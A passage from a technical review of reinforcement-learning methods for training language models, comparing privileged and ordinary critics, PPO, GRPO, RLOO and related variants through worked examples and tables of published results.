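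| Assorted reasoning puzzles | Correct answer | 8 | Slightly better than the ordinary critic; both beat the group average |
| Predicting a program's input or output | The other three answers and their rewards | 4 | Better than both; the ordinary critic was slightly worse than the group average |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | 4 | Better than both, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

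Sudoku probably benefited most because a move can look fine and still make the puzzle impossible to finish. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to notice this, but a critic that sees the solved grid only has to compare the move with it. The privileged critic also had higher explained variance in every experiment, and the experiments with the smallest and largest gaps in explained variance also had the smallest and largest gaps in reward.

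These results are for rewards on the training tasks, so they don't show whether the policy became better at new ones. Qi and colleagues measured both training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025, which the policy had not trained on. On their small set of 1,460 mathematics problems, giving the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster and more steadily. AIME accuracy also rose faster but began to decline earlier. On the set of about 40,000 problems, the reference answer improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. Giving the critic official solutions helped modestly, even though only about 7,300 of the problems had one. The early decline on the small set therefore looks like ordinary overfitting that came sooner because training was faster. The lambda of 0.99 in that test may have contributed, since the policy also overfitted at that setting without a privileged critic.

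Other attempts at the same problem can be more useful than the answer. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, sampled eight answers per problem and, where possible, showed the critic one correct and one incorrect attempt besides the answer it was scoring. If all the other attempts had failed, it got two of them and the reference answer. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters at lambda 1 and averaged accuracy over five sets of competition problems:

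| Critic's extra information | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Reference answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Other attempts, without correctness labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Labelled attempts with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Labelled attempts with opposite outcomes where possible | 50.3% | 51.6% |

GRPO scored 45.2% and 48.3%. With the full method, the 4B model reached 47.8% with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters, so better information partly made up for the critic's smaller size.

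Liang, Tang and colleagues also compared the critics with Monte Carlo values from 256 continuations. Near the end of an answer, the squared error was about 0.05 with the labelled attempts and 0.15 without. But the correlation between changes in the privileged critic's predictions and changes in the Monte Carlo values was only about 0.2 in the most common kinds of reasoning step, compared with nearly zero for PPO. The privileged critic was much better at predicting which answers would succeed than at identifying the steps that mattered.

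Showing the critic other attempts at the same mathematics problem helps because real critics are imperfect. The attempts show which results the checker accepts, which mistakes are common, and how the current policy tends to continue. If the policy is fixed, a perfect critic would make the same prediction with or without them, because the problem determines the correct answer and a separately sampled attempt has no bearing on how this one will end. The argument that other attempts reduce uncertainty that the text alone leaves open therefore can't be quite right in this case.

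### What the critic needs to know about the policy

A value is a forecast about one particular policy, so a correct plan that requires a difficult calculation may have a high value for a strong model and a low one for a weak model.

Shan and colleagues therefore describe the policy in the prompt of their reasoning critic, GenAC. The prompt gives the policy's size and its average success rate, 29% in their example, and asks the critic to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution. They tested the description on GPT-5 and on GenAC, using the squared error against Monte Carlo values:

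| Critic | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with no training on the policy's results | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| GenAC, before any training | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| GenAC, after imitating GPT-5's analyses | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| GenAC, after also training on the policy's results | 0.058 | 0.051 |

GPT-5 is far better at math than the 8-billion-parameter policy, but it can recognise a promising step without being able to predict whether that policy will go on to solve the problem. Giving GPT-5 a description of the policy closed only about a third of the gap between it and the fully trained GenAC. Most of the information a critic needs about the policy seems to come from seeing the policy's results. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the facts about the policy from the effect of the instruction to infer its ability.

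The average success rate is a running average of rewards, which changes as the policy improves. It has to be computed from earlier batches to meet the independence condition. An average that included the current answer's reward would depend partly on that answer's outcome, though the effect would be tiny in a large batch.

Other attempts at the same problem give the critic more detailed information about the policy. Manvi and colleagues trained a critic for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could use up to 32 such attempts, along with their rewards. Its loss was lower than with the reference answer alone, and more attempts reduced it further, with diminishing returns. In a small test on 16 answers, the squared error in the middle third of an answer fell from 0.29 without extra information to 0.12. However, including so many attempts requires a very long context, which adds to the memory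 that critics already need.

### Why the critic still needs the text so far

A critic given hidden information still needs to see what the policy has seen. This problem first came up in robotics and navigation, where designers can give a critic a simulator's full state while the policy has only its own observations. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows the problems that arise when the critic receives the hidden state but not the history (the policy's past observations and actions).

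In one test task, an agent must choose between two sides of a fork, with heaven on one side and hell on the other. It can first visit a priest to learn which side is which. Suppose an agent that has visited the priest always chooses correctly and one that hasn't is right half the time, so the true values at the fork are 1 and 0.5. If a critic receives only the current state, its input includes where heaven is but not whether the agent has visited the priest. If half the agents reaching the fork have visited, the critic predicts 0.75 for all of them. When training uses the critic's later predictions to evaluate the visit, the visit gets no credit for the information it provided.

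In general, the state's value isn't even well defined, because the agent's next move depends on a history that the state doesn't record. Baisero and Amato prove that where it is well defined, it is generally still a biased estimate of the value given the history. Giving the critic both removes the bias:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(h,s) \mid h\,],$$

where $h$ is the history and $s$ the hidden state. In their eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method, the state-only critic did well in one, and in the others it failed, became unstable or settled on poor behaviour. The critic with both inputs was among the best in every task and was the only one to solve either version of the heaven-and-hell task. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the proof from the full state to other hidden signals that depend on it.

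This bias matters because the experiments used one-step bootstrapping (lambda 0). At lambda 1, a state-only critic would be a poor baseline but would leave the average update unchanged, because the state is independent of the next action given the history. The privileged critics for language models described above avoid the problem at every lambda because they also see the whole text so far. The problem could return if designers saved memory by giving the critic only a rubric and the latest paragraph, or only the state of a customer's account without the conversation. The critic then couldn't distinguish an assistant that had asked the right question from one that hadn't.

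Baisero and Amato also doubt that the hidden state helps by making the values more informative, since the update needs only the average value given the history. They suggest that the hidden state is a ready-made feature that makes this average easier to learn. The same explanation fits critics that see reference answers and other attempts in mathematics.

### What could a grading standard pass on to the policy?

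Training can also use hidden information without a critic. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives the answer or feedback, and the policy learns to imitate the copy's token choices. The copy may rely on hints that the policy won't have later. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, calls this problem leakage. A privileged critic at lambda 1 avoids it because the critic doesn't change the average update. But Venkatraman and colleagues point out that, unlike self-distillation, such a critic can't use feedback on the finished answer.

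At lambda 1, showing the critic the rubric doesn't change the policy's objective. The judge's scores already train the policy on the rubric, though a better critic may help the policy learn a flaw in the rubric sooner.

Below lambda 1, the critic's interpretation of the rubric affects which tokens get credit. Suppose the rubric requires the correct refund deadline, and the critic's prediction rises as soon as the reply mentions any deadline. Like the confident phrase in the earlier example, the mention keeps some undeserved credit even if the prediction later falls back. At lambda 0.99, it keeps 63% if the prediction falls back after 100 tokens. An exact critic wouldn't make this mistake, but a real one may match keywords, and a rubric gives it more keywords to match. Because the policy doesn't see the rubric, it would learn to do what earns credit across many rubrics, such as stating a deadline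 whether or not it knows one.

A lambda very close to 1 limits this risk. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888 on the reasoning puzzles, a value that keeps about 40% of the final reward's weight across 8,192 tokens. This small change improved rewards with both ordinary and privileged critics. At that setting, the mistaken deadline would keep only about 1% of its credit if the prediction fell back after 100 tokens, and about 11% if it fell back after 1,000.

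The best results from a privileged critic so far come from the other extreme. Manvi and colleagues trained the policy on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, using a critic that they had already trained and then frozen:

| AIME 2025 accuracy | Lambda 0.99 | Lambda 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Critic with other attempts and their rewards | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The untrained policy scored 9.5% and GRPO reached 19.0%. These results are strong evidence that extra information can make a critic accurate enough to assign credit by itself. The comparison with GRPO is less even, because the critic had learned from a large set of earlier answers and could see other attempts at each problem. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploitation. The critic scored all 1,024 answers once, before training began, so the policy could not learn which new phrases raised the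 critic's predictions.

Qi and colleagues' test with open-ended prompts and an AI judge is the closest to preference training. Giving the critic the judge's rubric for each prompt raised the critic's explained variance but didn't improve the policy's scores. They suggest that the task may have been too simple to benefit. The rubric may also have helped the critic mainly to predict which prompts would get low scores, rather than which sentences in an answer deserve credit.

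Qi and colleagues kept lambda below 1, so showing the critic the rubric did affect the credit each token received. But they compared only the policies' average scores, and two policies with the same average can still have learned different behaviors. It is still untested whether the rubric changed how the policy wrote, or made it more likely to satisfy a rubric's wording without giving a better answer.

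## What do critic-free methods use instead of a critic?

The privileged critic that needs the least compute requires no training. It predicts that an answer will earn the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that RLOO uses exactly this prediction as its baseline. GRPO uses nearly the same one.

The average reward of the other $K-1$ answers in a group of $K$ is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value before any answer tokens are generated. It is independent of the answer being scored, as a baseline must be, and its only error is sampling noise. If the rewards on a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, an answer's advantage has variance $\sigma^2$ with an exact baseline and $\sigma^2 K/(K-1)$ with this average. That is twice the variance for groups of two, but only about 7% more for groups of 16.

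### One group of four answers

Suppose an assistant writes four replies, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. For the best reply, RLOO averages the other three scores to get 0.37, so the advantage is +0.53. GRPO includes the reply's own score in the average, so the average is 0.5 and the difference is +0.40. The original version of GRPO then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, 0.255.

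| Reward | RLOO | Group average subtracted, no division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.18 |

Every figure in the third column is three quarters of the RLOO figure. In general,

$$R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big).$$

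Using an answer's own reward in its baseline breaks the independence condition, but this only shortens the step. Wei and colleagues show that the expected update still points exactly along the true gradient, and they note that the gradient's overall size makes little difference with common optimisers. GRPO's advantages are therefore practically the same as RLOO's if they aren't divided by the standard deviation.

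ReMax and REINFORCE++ use other baselines. ReMax generates one extra answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then subtracts that answer's reward from the reward of each sampled reply. If the extra answer scores 0.6, the four replies get +0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. This baseline also leaves the average update unchanged, but a single answer's reward can be well above or below the policy's usual reward.

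REINFORCE++ compares each reply with the whole batch, across all prompts, so it can work with one reply per prompt. If the batch has an average reward of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the four replies get advantages of +0.8, −0.8, −1.2 and −2.0. The batch average doesn't account for how hard each prompt is, so even a decent reply to a difficult prompt can get a negative advantage, which makes the updates noisier. A variant first subtracts the average reward of the replies to the same prompt.

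### The same credit for every token

Apart from the KL penalty, all four methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. In effect, they use the value of the bare prompt as the baseline throughout the answer, which makes the update noisier without biasing it. By the last sentence of the refund reply, for example, the invented policy has cut the chance of approval to 0.2, but a group average would still put it at about 0.5. The average squared advantage at that point would be 0.16 with an exact critic and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5.

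Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *VALUE-GRADIENT HYPOTHESIS OF RL FOR LLMS* that critic-free training assigns credit more finely than this. A transformer's attention layers connect each token to all earlier ones, so part of the gradient for a late token flows back into the network's representation of earlier text. They show that in an idealised model, where text is continuous and the reward is differentiable, this signal equals the gradient of the value on average. For real tokens, they bound the error, which is small where the policy is nearly certain of its next token.

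This argument is weaker than it seems because the bound is loosest at the uncertain tokens, where credit matters most. Where the policy is nearly certain, it has little to decide. The signal that flows back also uses the same advantage for every token in the answer. It can change how earlier text supports later tokens, but it contains no estimate of how a different earlier choice would have changed the reward. PPO's policy has the same attention layers, so this mechanism can't replace what a critic adds.

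### What the division does to prompts

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change the objective. It is easiest to see with rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $K$ answers succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. In a large group this approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success on the prompt, so the update follows

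$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

Training still raises $p$ on every prompt, but it no longer maximises the average of $p$. Prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy get extra weight, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a difficulty bias. For example, a small gain on a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time counts five times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time.

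Small groups limit the effect. Wei and colleagues calculate that with at most 16 answers and rewards of 0 and 1, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. An evenly split group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the most lopsided group gets only about twice as much weight as an evenly split one.

A reward model's scores can differ by very small amounts, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies those differences. If four replies score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, the average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as for four replies that score 0, 1, 0 and 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.005 in size for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

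A gap of 0.01 between two replies' rewards may be nothing but error in the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the division raises the minimum noise in a prompt's update in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. A small consistent preference may do more harm than noise. If the reward model slightly favours longer replies, the preference hardly matters while replies differ in quality, but when they are all equally good, length determines which get full-size positive updates. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this effect in reasoning tasks with a deliberate length discount. When every answer in a group was correct, the discount left tiny differences between their rewards, and the division turned these into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers.

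Experiments mostly support dropping the division when rewards are graded or close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved results with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found, in a small diagnostic run with an AI judge, that training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that dropping the division steadied training on reasoning tasks when the rewards in a group were nearly all alike.

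Extreme reweighting doesn't always hurt learning. Wei and colleagues compared the standard deviations of different groups in Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole. In the shortest version, the 95th percentile of these standard deviations grew to 300,000 times the 5th, yet dividing by them did no harm because even tiny batches were enough to learn the task. In a longer version, the ratio reached only 657, but GRPO with the division fell behind.

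One result also clearly favours the division. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for output format. With the division, 76% of outputs had the right format, compared with none in any of five runs without it. Removing the division lowered accuracy only from 30.2% to 29.3%. Without the division, the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward because it varied more. Normalising each reward separately did better than either version, with 81% of outputs in the right format. However, the division doesn't always help when rewards compete. *MULTI-REWARD HACKING* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simplified model that adds an easy reward to a hard one, GRPO drifts towards the easy reward with or without the division.

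### Winning more often or winning by more

With graded rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can change which answer training favours for a given prompt. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO then maximises how often an answer beats another one from the policy, regardless of the margin.

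Suppose the assistant can answer refund questions in two styles. A careful reply always scores 0.70. A confident reply scores 0.75 four times in five, but one time in five it invents a policy and scores 0. RLOO favours the careful style because its average score is higher, 0.70 against 0.60. In groups of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the higher-scoring reply an advantage of +1 and the other an advantage of -1. A confident reply beats a careful one 80% of the time, so its average advantage against it is $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$, and training favours the confident style.

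Larger groups don't necessarily prevent this. When all but one of a group's $K$ replies score the same, the remaining reply's advantage is $+\sqrt{K-1}$ or $-\sqrt{K-1}$, regardless of how much its score differs. If the policy currently writes almost only careful replies, a rare confident one in a group of eight therefore gets +2.6 four times in five and −2.6 otherwise, an average of +1.6, so the confident style spreads at first. The outcome depends on the styles' average scores again only when groups are large enough to contain many replies of both styles, because the standard deviation is then almost the same from group to group.

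*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related effect when models predicted the probability of uncertain events. An overconfident forecast usually scores slightly better than a well-calibrated one, but occasionally scores much worse. GRPO produced overconfident models, but their predictions were well calibrated when it didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The study used events with known outcomes rather than preference data, but a rater's approval is also uncertain, and the same arithmetic applies.

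The distortion is large enough to measure in a trained model. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated how often a model should give each of two answers once training settles, when a diversity bonus keeps both in use. In groups of four, the division moved the expected share of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained that way ended at 0.695. The shift didn't shrink steadily as groups grew.

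### What a KL penalty in the loss restrains

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the training loss, and the penalty changes in the process. For each sampled answer, GRPO computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this equals the usual KL divergence. But training follows the gradient, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient is that of the reverse KL divergence, in which the two models swap places.

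The two penalties resist change differently. The table gives the strength with which each one pushes an answer's probability back down (positive) or back up (negative), before multiplying by $\beta$:

| Answer's probability compared with the starting model | Usual penalty, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | GRPO's penalty, $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | +4.6 | +0.99 |
| 2 times higher | +0.69 | +0.50 |
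| 2 times lower | −0.69 | −1 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |

GRPO's penalty strongly resists the loss of answers the starting model would have written, which should help preserve variety. But its resistance to answers the model has come to favour during training never exceeds 1, however rarely the starting model wrote them. This limit is a problem in preference training because an answer the starting model almost never wrote is likely to be outside the range that the reward model can judge.

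Vojnovic and Yun analyse whole answers, while implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. The same algebra holds for each next token, but moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes which penalties affect a token. When the penalty is part of the reward, a token's advantage includes the penalties that come after it. When it is in the loss, each penalty acts only on its own token, so a token that leads the policy into unfamiliar text isn't penalised for what follows.

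### How GRPO weighs the reward against the starting model

Together, the division and the new penalty change the policy that training is heading for. Standard preference training aims for a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling, a way of combining two opinions by multiplying them, here the starting model's and the reward model's. An answer's probability depends on how much better its score is. Vojnovic and Yun derive where GRPO settles instead:

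$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \big(P(y) - \bar P\big)/\beta},$$

where $P(y)$ is the average advantage of answer $y$ in a group of the policy's answers, and $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ over those answers.

To see the difference, take a prompt with only two possible answers, and suppose that the starting model gives the one with the higher score a probability of 1%. Set $\beta$ to 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in TRL, a widely used training library. Their formulas give these final probabilities for the higher-scoring answer:

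| Method | Scores 0.71 and 0.70 | Scores 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | 1.3% | practically 100% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 96% | 96% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The standard method treats a gap of 0.01 as weak evidence and barely moves the policy, while GRPO moves it almost all the way for either gap. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods is a little unfair because developers tune it to the scale of the reward, but no choice of $\beta$ makes GRPO's results differ between the two columns.

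Variation in scores between samples of the same answer softens this result only in part. If the better answer wins just 60% of comparisons in groups of two, a policy trained with GRPO still ends up giving that answer 80% of the time. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it, so the penalty weakens as the policy settles on one answer.

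These calculations apply to a policy that has finished training, and they leave out clipping. Vojnovic and Yun also show how to undo the change. Dropping the division restores the usual reward term, and correcting the penalty's gradient restores the penalty's usual effect. The factor $(K-1)/K$ still shrinks the reward term but not a penalty in the loss, so in groups of two the penalty has twice its usual weight relative to the reward.

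### Averaging by response length

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token is weighted by the advantage divided by the answer's length. With an advantage of −1, that weight is −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The loss therefore penalizes each token less in longer failed answers and reinforces each token more in shorter successful ones.

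Liu, Chen and colleagues replace the division by each answer's length with division by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, and remove the division by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, so it is close to RLOO, which already existed.

The comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics problems once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On test problems, the Dr. GRPO model's incorrect answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, with no loss of accuracy. The incorrect answers are the better evidence, because length averaging should make wrong answers longer and right ones shorter, rather than lengthen all answers. But Dr. GRPO makes two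 changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from length averaging.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. Each one averages by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect the practice comes from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the average is harmless. Training with one of these PPO implementations can therefore lengthen wrong answers even if the critic is perfect. Venkatraman and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so every token in it has the same weight.

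### Does ignoring unanimous groups bias the advantages?

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, and many implementations discard the group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of a prompt's difficulty. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and samples eight answers. Every answer fails in 43% of groups. In the groups with mixed results, the average success rate is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high. A correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90. On easy prompts the baseline is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

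This skew probably doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. The drop from 0.90 to 0.79 comes entirely from the factor $(K-1)/K$, which is 7/8 here. Wrong answers in mixed groups get too large a penalty, −0.17 instead of −0.10, but those in the discarded groups get none, and the average over all groups is −0.09, again 7/8 of the correct value. A unanimous group contributes nothing to the update whether or not training keeps it, so discarding it can't change the direction of the average update for that prompt if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is unbiased when all groups are counted.

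Discarding groups matters if it changes how much each prompt counts. For example, if training resamples a prompt until it gets a mixed group, very hard and very easy prompts would gain weight. Yang and colleagues' correction tracks the policy's progress and gives harder prompts more weight. It improved GRPO and its variants on five sets of mathematics problems, but the extra weight on hard problems could explain that improvement even if there was no harmful bias to correct.

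### Fixed distortions in place of learned errors

Removing the critic eliminates one learned source of error, though the reward model remains as another. GRPO adds distortions of its own, but these are known from its formula and work the same way in every run, whereas a critic's errors can differ from one random seed to the next. Developers can remove most of GRPO's distortions by changing a few lines of code, as Dr. GRPO does. Giving every token in an answer equal credit is harder to avoid without estimating values partway through the answer. It adds noise, which larger batches reduce.

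## Is training more stable with or without a critic?

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO trains more stably than PPO, partly because they use "stable" to mean three things. It can mean that training doesn't collapse, that repeated runs end with similar scores, or that a policy's score on new problems stays high after it has risen. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, but an influential early comparison used human preferences.

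### The case against PPO in preference training

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations, with reward models trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 stood in for human judges and compared each policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won:

| Method | What the critic does | Summaries, Pythia model | Conversation, Pythia model | Conversation, Llama model |
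|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | No critic, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | No critic | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with lambda set to 1 and no clipping. Switching from PPO to this method gained 3 to 20 points, and also removing the critic added only 0.3 to 3 more. This comparison is better evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. A separate test supports this. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered PPO's lambda from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell at each step. Turning off clipping made little difference. RLOO's further gain is harder to interpret because RLOO also learns from several answers to each prompt.

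PPO can probably do better than its worst result, which came from the Llama experiment. Its replies there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO. Something evidently went wrong with length, possibly because errors in the critic favoured ending an answer early.

Ahmadian and colleagues saw these results as support for their view that noise is mild in preference training, but their models' answers were only tens of tokens long. Later work trained models to write answers of thousands of tokens and to act as agents over dozens of turns, where noise could matter much more.

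### Measuring bias and noise together

Wei and colleagues compare PPO and GRPO by how closely their updates point in the right direction. They ignore the length of the update because common optimisers largely do so too. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g$ is the estimate from a single answer, they define

$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2}.$$

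The alignment $c$ shows how well the average update points along the true gradient. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimates scatter around their average, and a good critic reduces it. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine similarity between the update and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

When the batch size equals the noise scale, the update reaches about 71% of the best possible similarity, $c$. Larger batches bring the similarity closer to $c$ but can't raise $c$ itself. A method with little noise and some bias can therefore do better than a noisier, less biased one at small batch sizes but worse at large ones.

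Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, and PPO with light bootstrapping has 0.98 and 1,000. The formula then gives these similarities:

| Answers per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2,167 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
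| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at the batch size where the two similarities are equal:

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1+500/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2000/B}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{0.64 \times 2000 - 500}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2167.$$

Against lightly bootstrapped PPO, the crossover comes only at a batch size of about 23,000 answers, where the two methods are so close that training would probably give about the same result with either. If a harder task made both methods four times as noisy, each crossover would occur at a batch size four times as large.

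Gradients tend to be noisier on longer tasks. Without a baseline, an answer's gradient is its reward times the sum of $\nabla \log \pi$ over its tokens. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their average squared sizes add up. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance is therefore at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is the largest average squared size of any one term.

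The same bound helps explain why simple methods worked for Ahmadian and colleagues. The answers in their experiments were short, so $H$ was small, and a well-trained model often gives nearly all the probability to one next token, which makes many of the terms small. A term's average squared size, measured on the scores that the model turns into probabilities, is $1-\sum p^2$, which is about 0.02 when one token has a 99% chance and 0.9 when ten tokens are equally likely. A long answer from the same model can still be noisy because it has many more terms.

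Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged body learns to run. They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's predictions were typically off by only 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As HalfCheetah attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032.

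In HalfCheetah, the critic introduced bias but didn't always reduce noise. PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavily bootstrapped PPO also lost more alignment as training went on.

### More than 1,200 training runs

Wei and colleagues then compared the methods in full training, with the same number of answers per update and the same policy objective. They used the control tasks, mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, and terminal tasks, which a 4-billion-parameter model carried out by typing commands. The terminal agents could use up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. An automatic check supplied the reward for both language models.

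They varied PPO's reliance on the critic through the length-based rule for lambda. With the constant $\alpha$ at 0.1, the final reward has almost no weight for the first token of a long answer. The weight is 14% at 0.5 and 51% at 1.5. The language models' average test scores were:

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
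| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO did better than GRPO at small batch sizes. At large ones, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO, much as in the worked example. The effect of task length was clearer in the control tasks. In Pendulum, GRPO outperformed PPO with $\alpha$ = 0.1 starting at a batch size of 4 when the task lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and only at 65,536 when it lasted 200. In the 200-action version of HalfCheetah, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size.

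PPO did well on these control tasks because its baseline changed as the task went on, not because of bootstrapping. At lambda 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, PPO scored within 0.004 of the version with $\alpha$ at 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the preference results of Ahmadian and colleagues better than the two teams' main claims suggest, since in both cases PPO did well when the critic provided little more than a baseline.

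GRPO also has a disadvantage at the smallest batch size that has little to do with critic quality. With four answers per batch, GRPO uses two answers to each of two mathematics problems, while PPO uses one answer to each of four. If both answers to a problem get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them. For a success rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least one half. PPO also sees more problems over the whole run. Wei and colleagues found that the number of answers per problem made little difference to the direction of an update in large batches, but that check can't measure what a policy loses by training on fewer problems for hundreds of updates.

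### When does a critic repay its cost?

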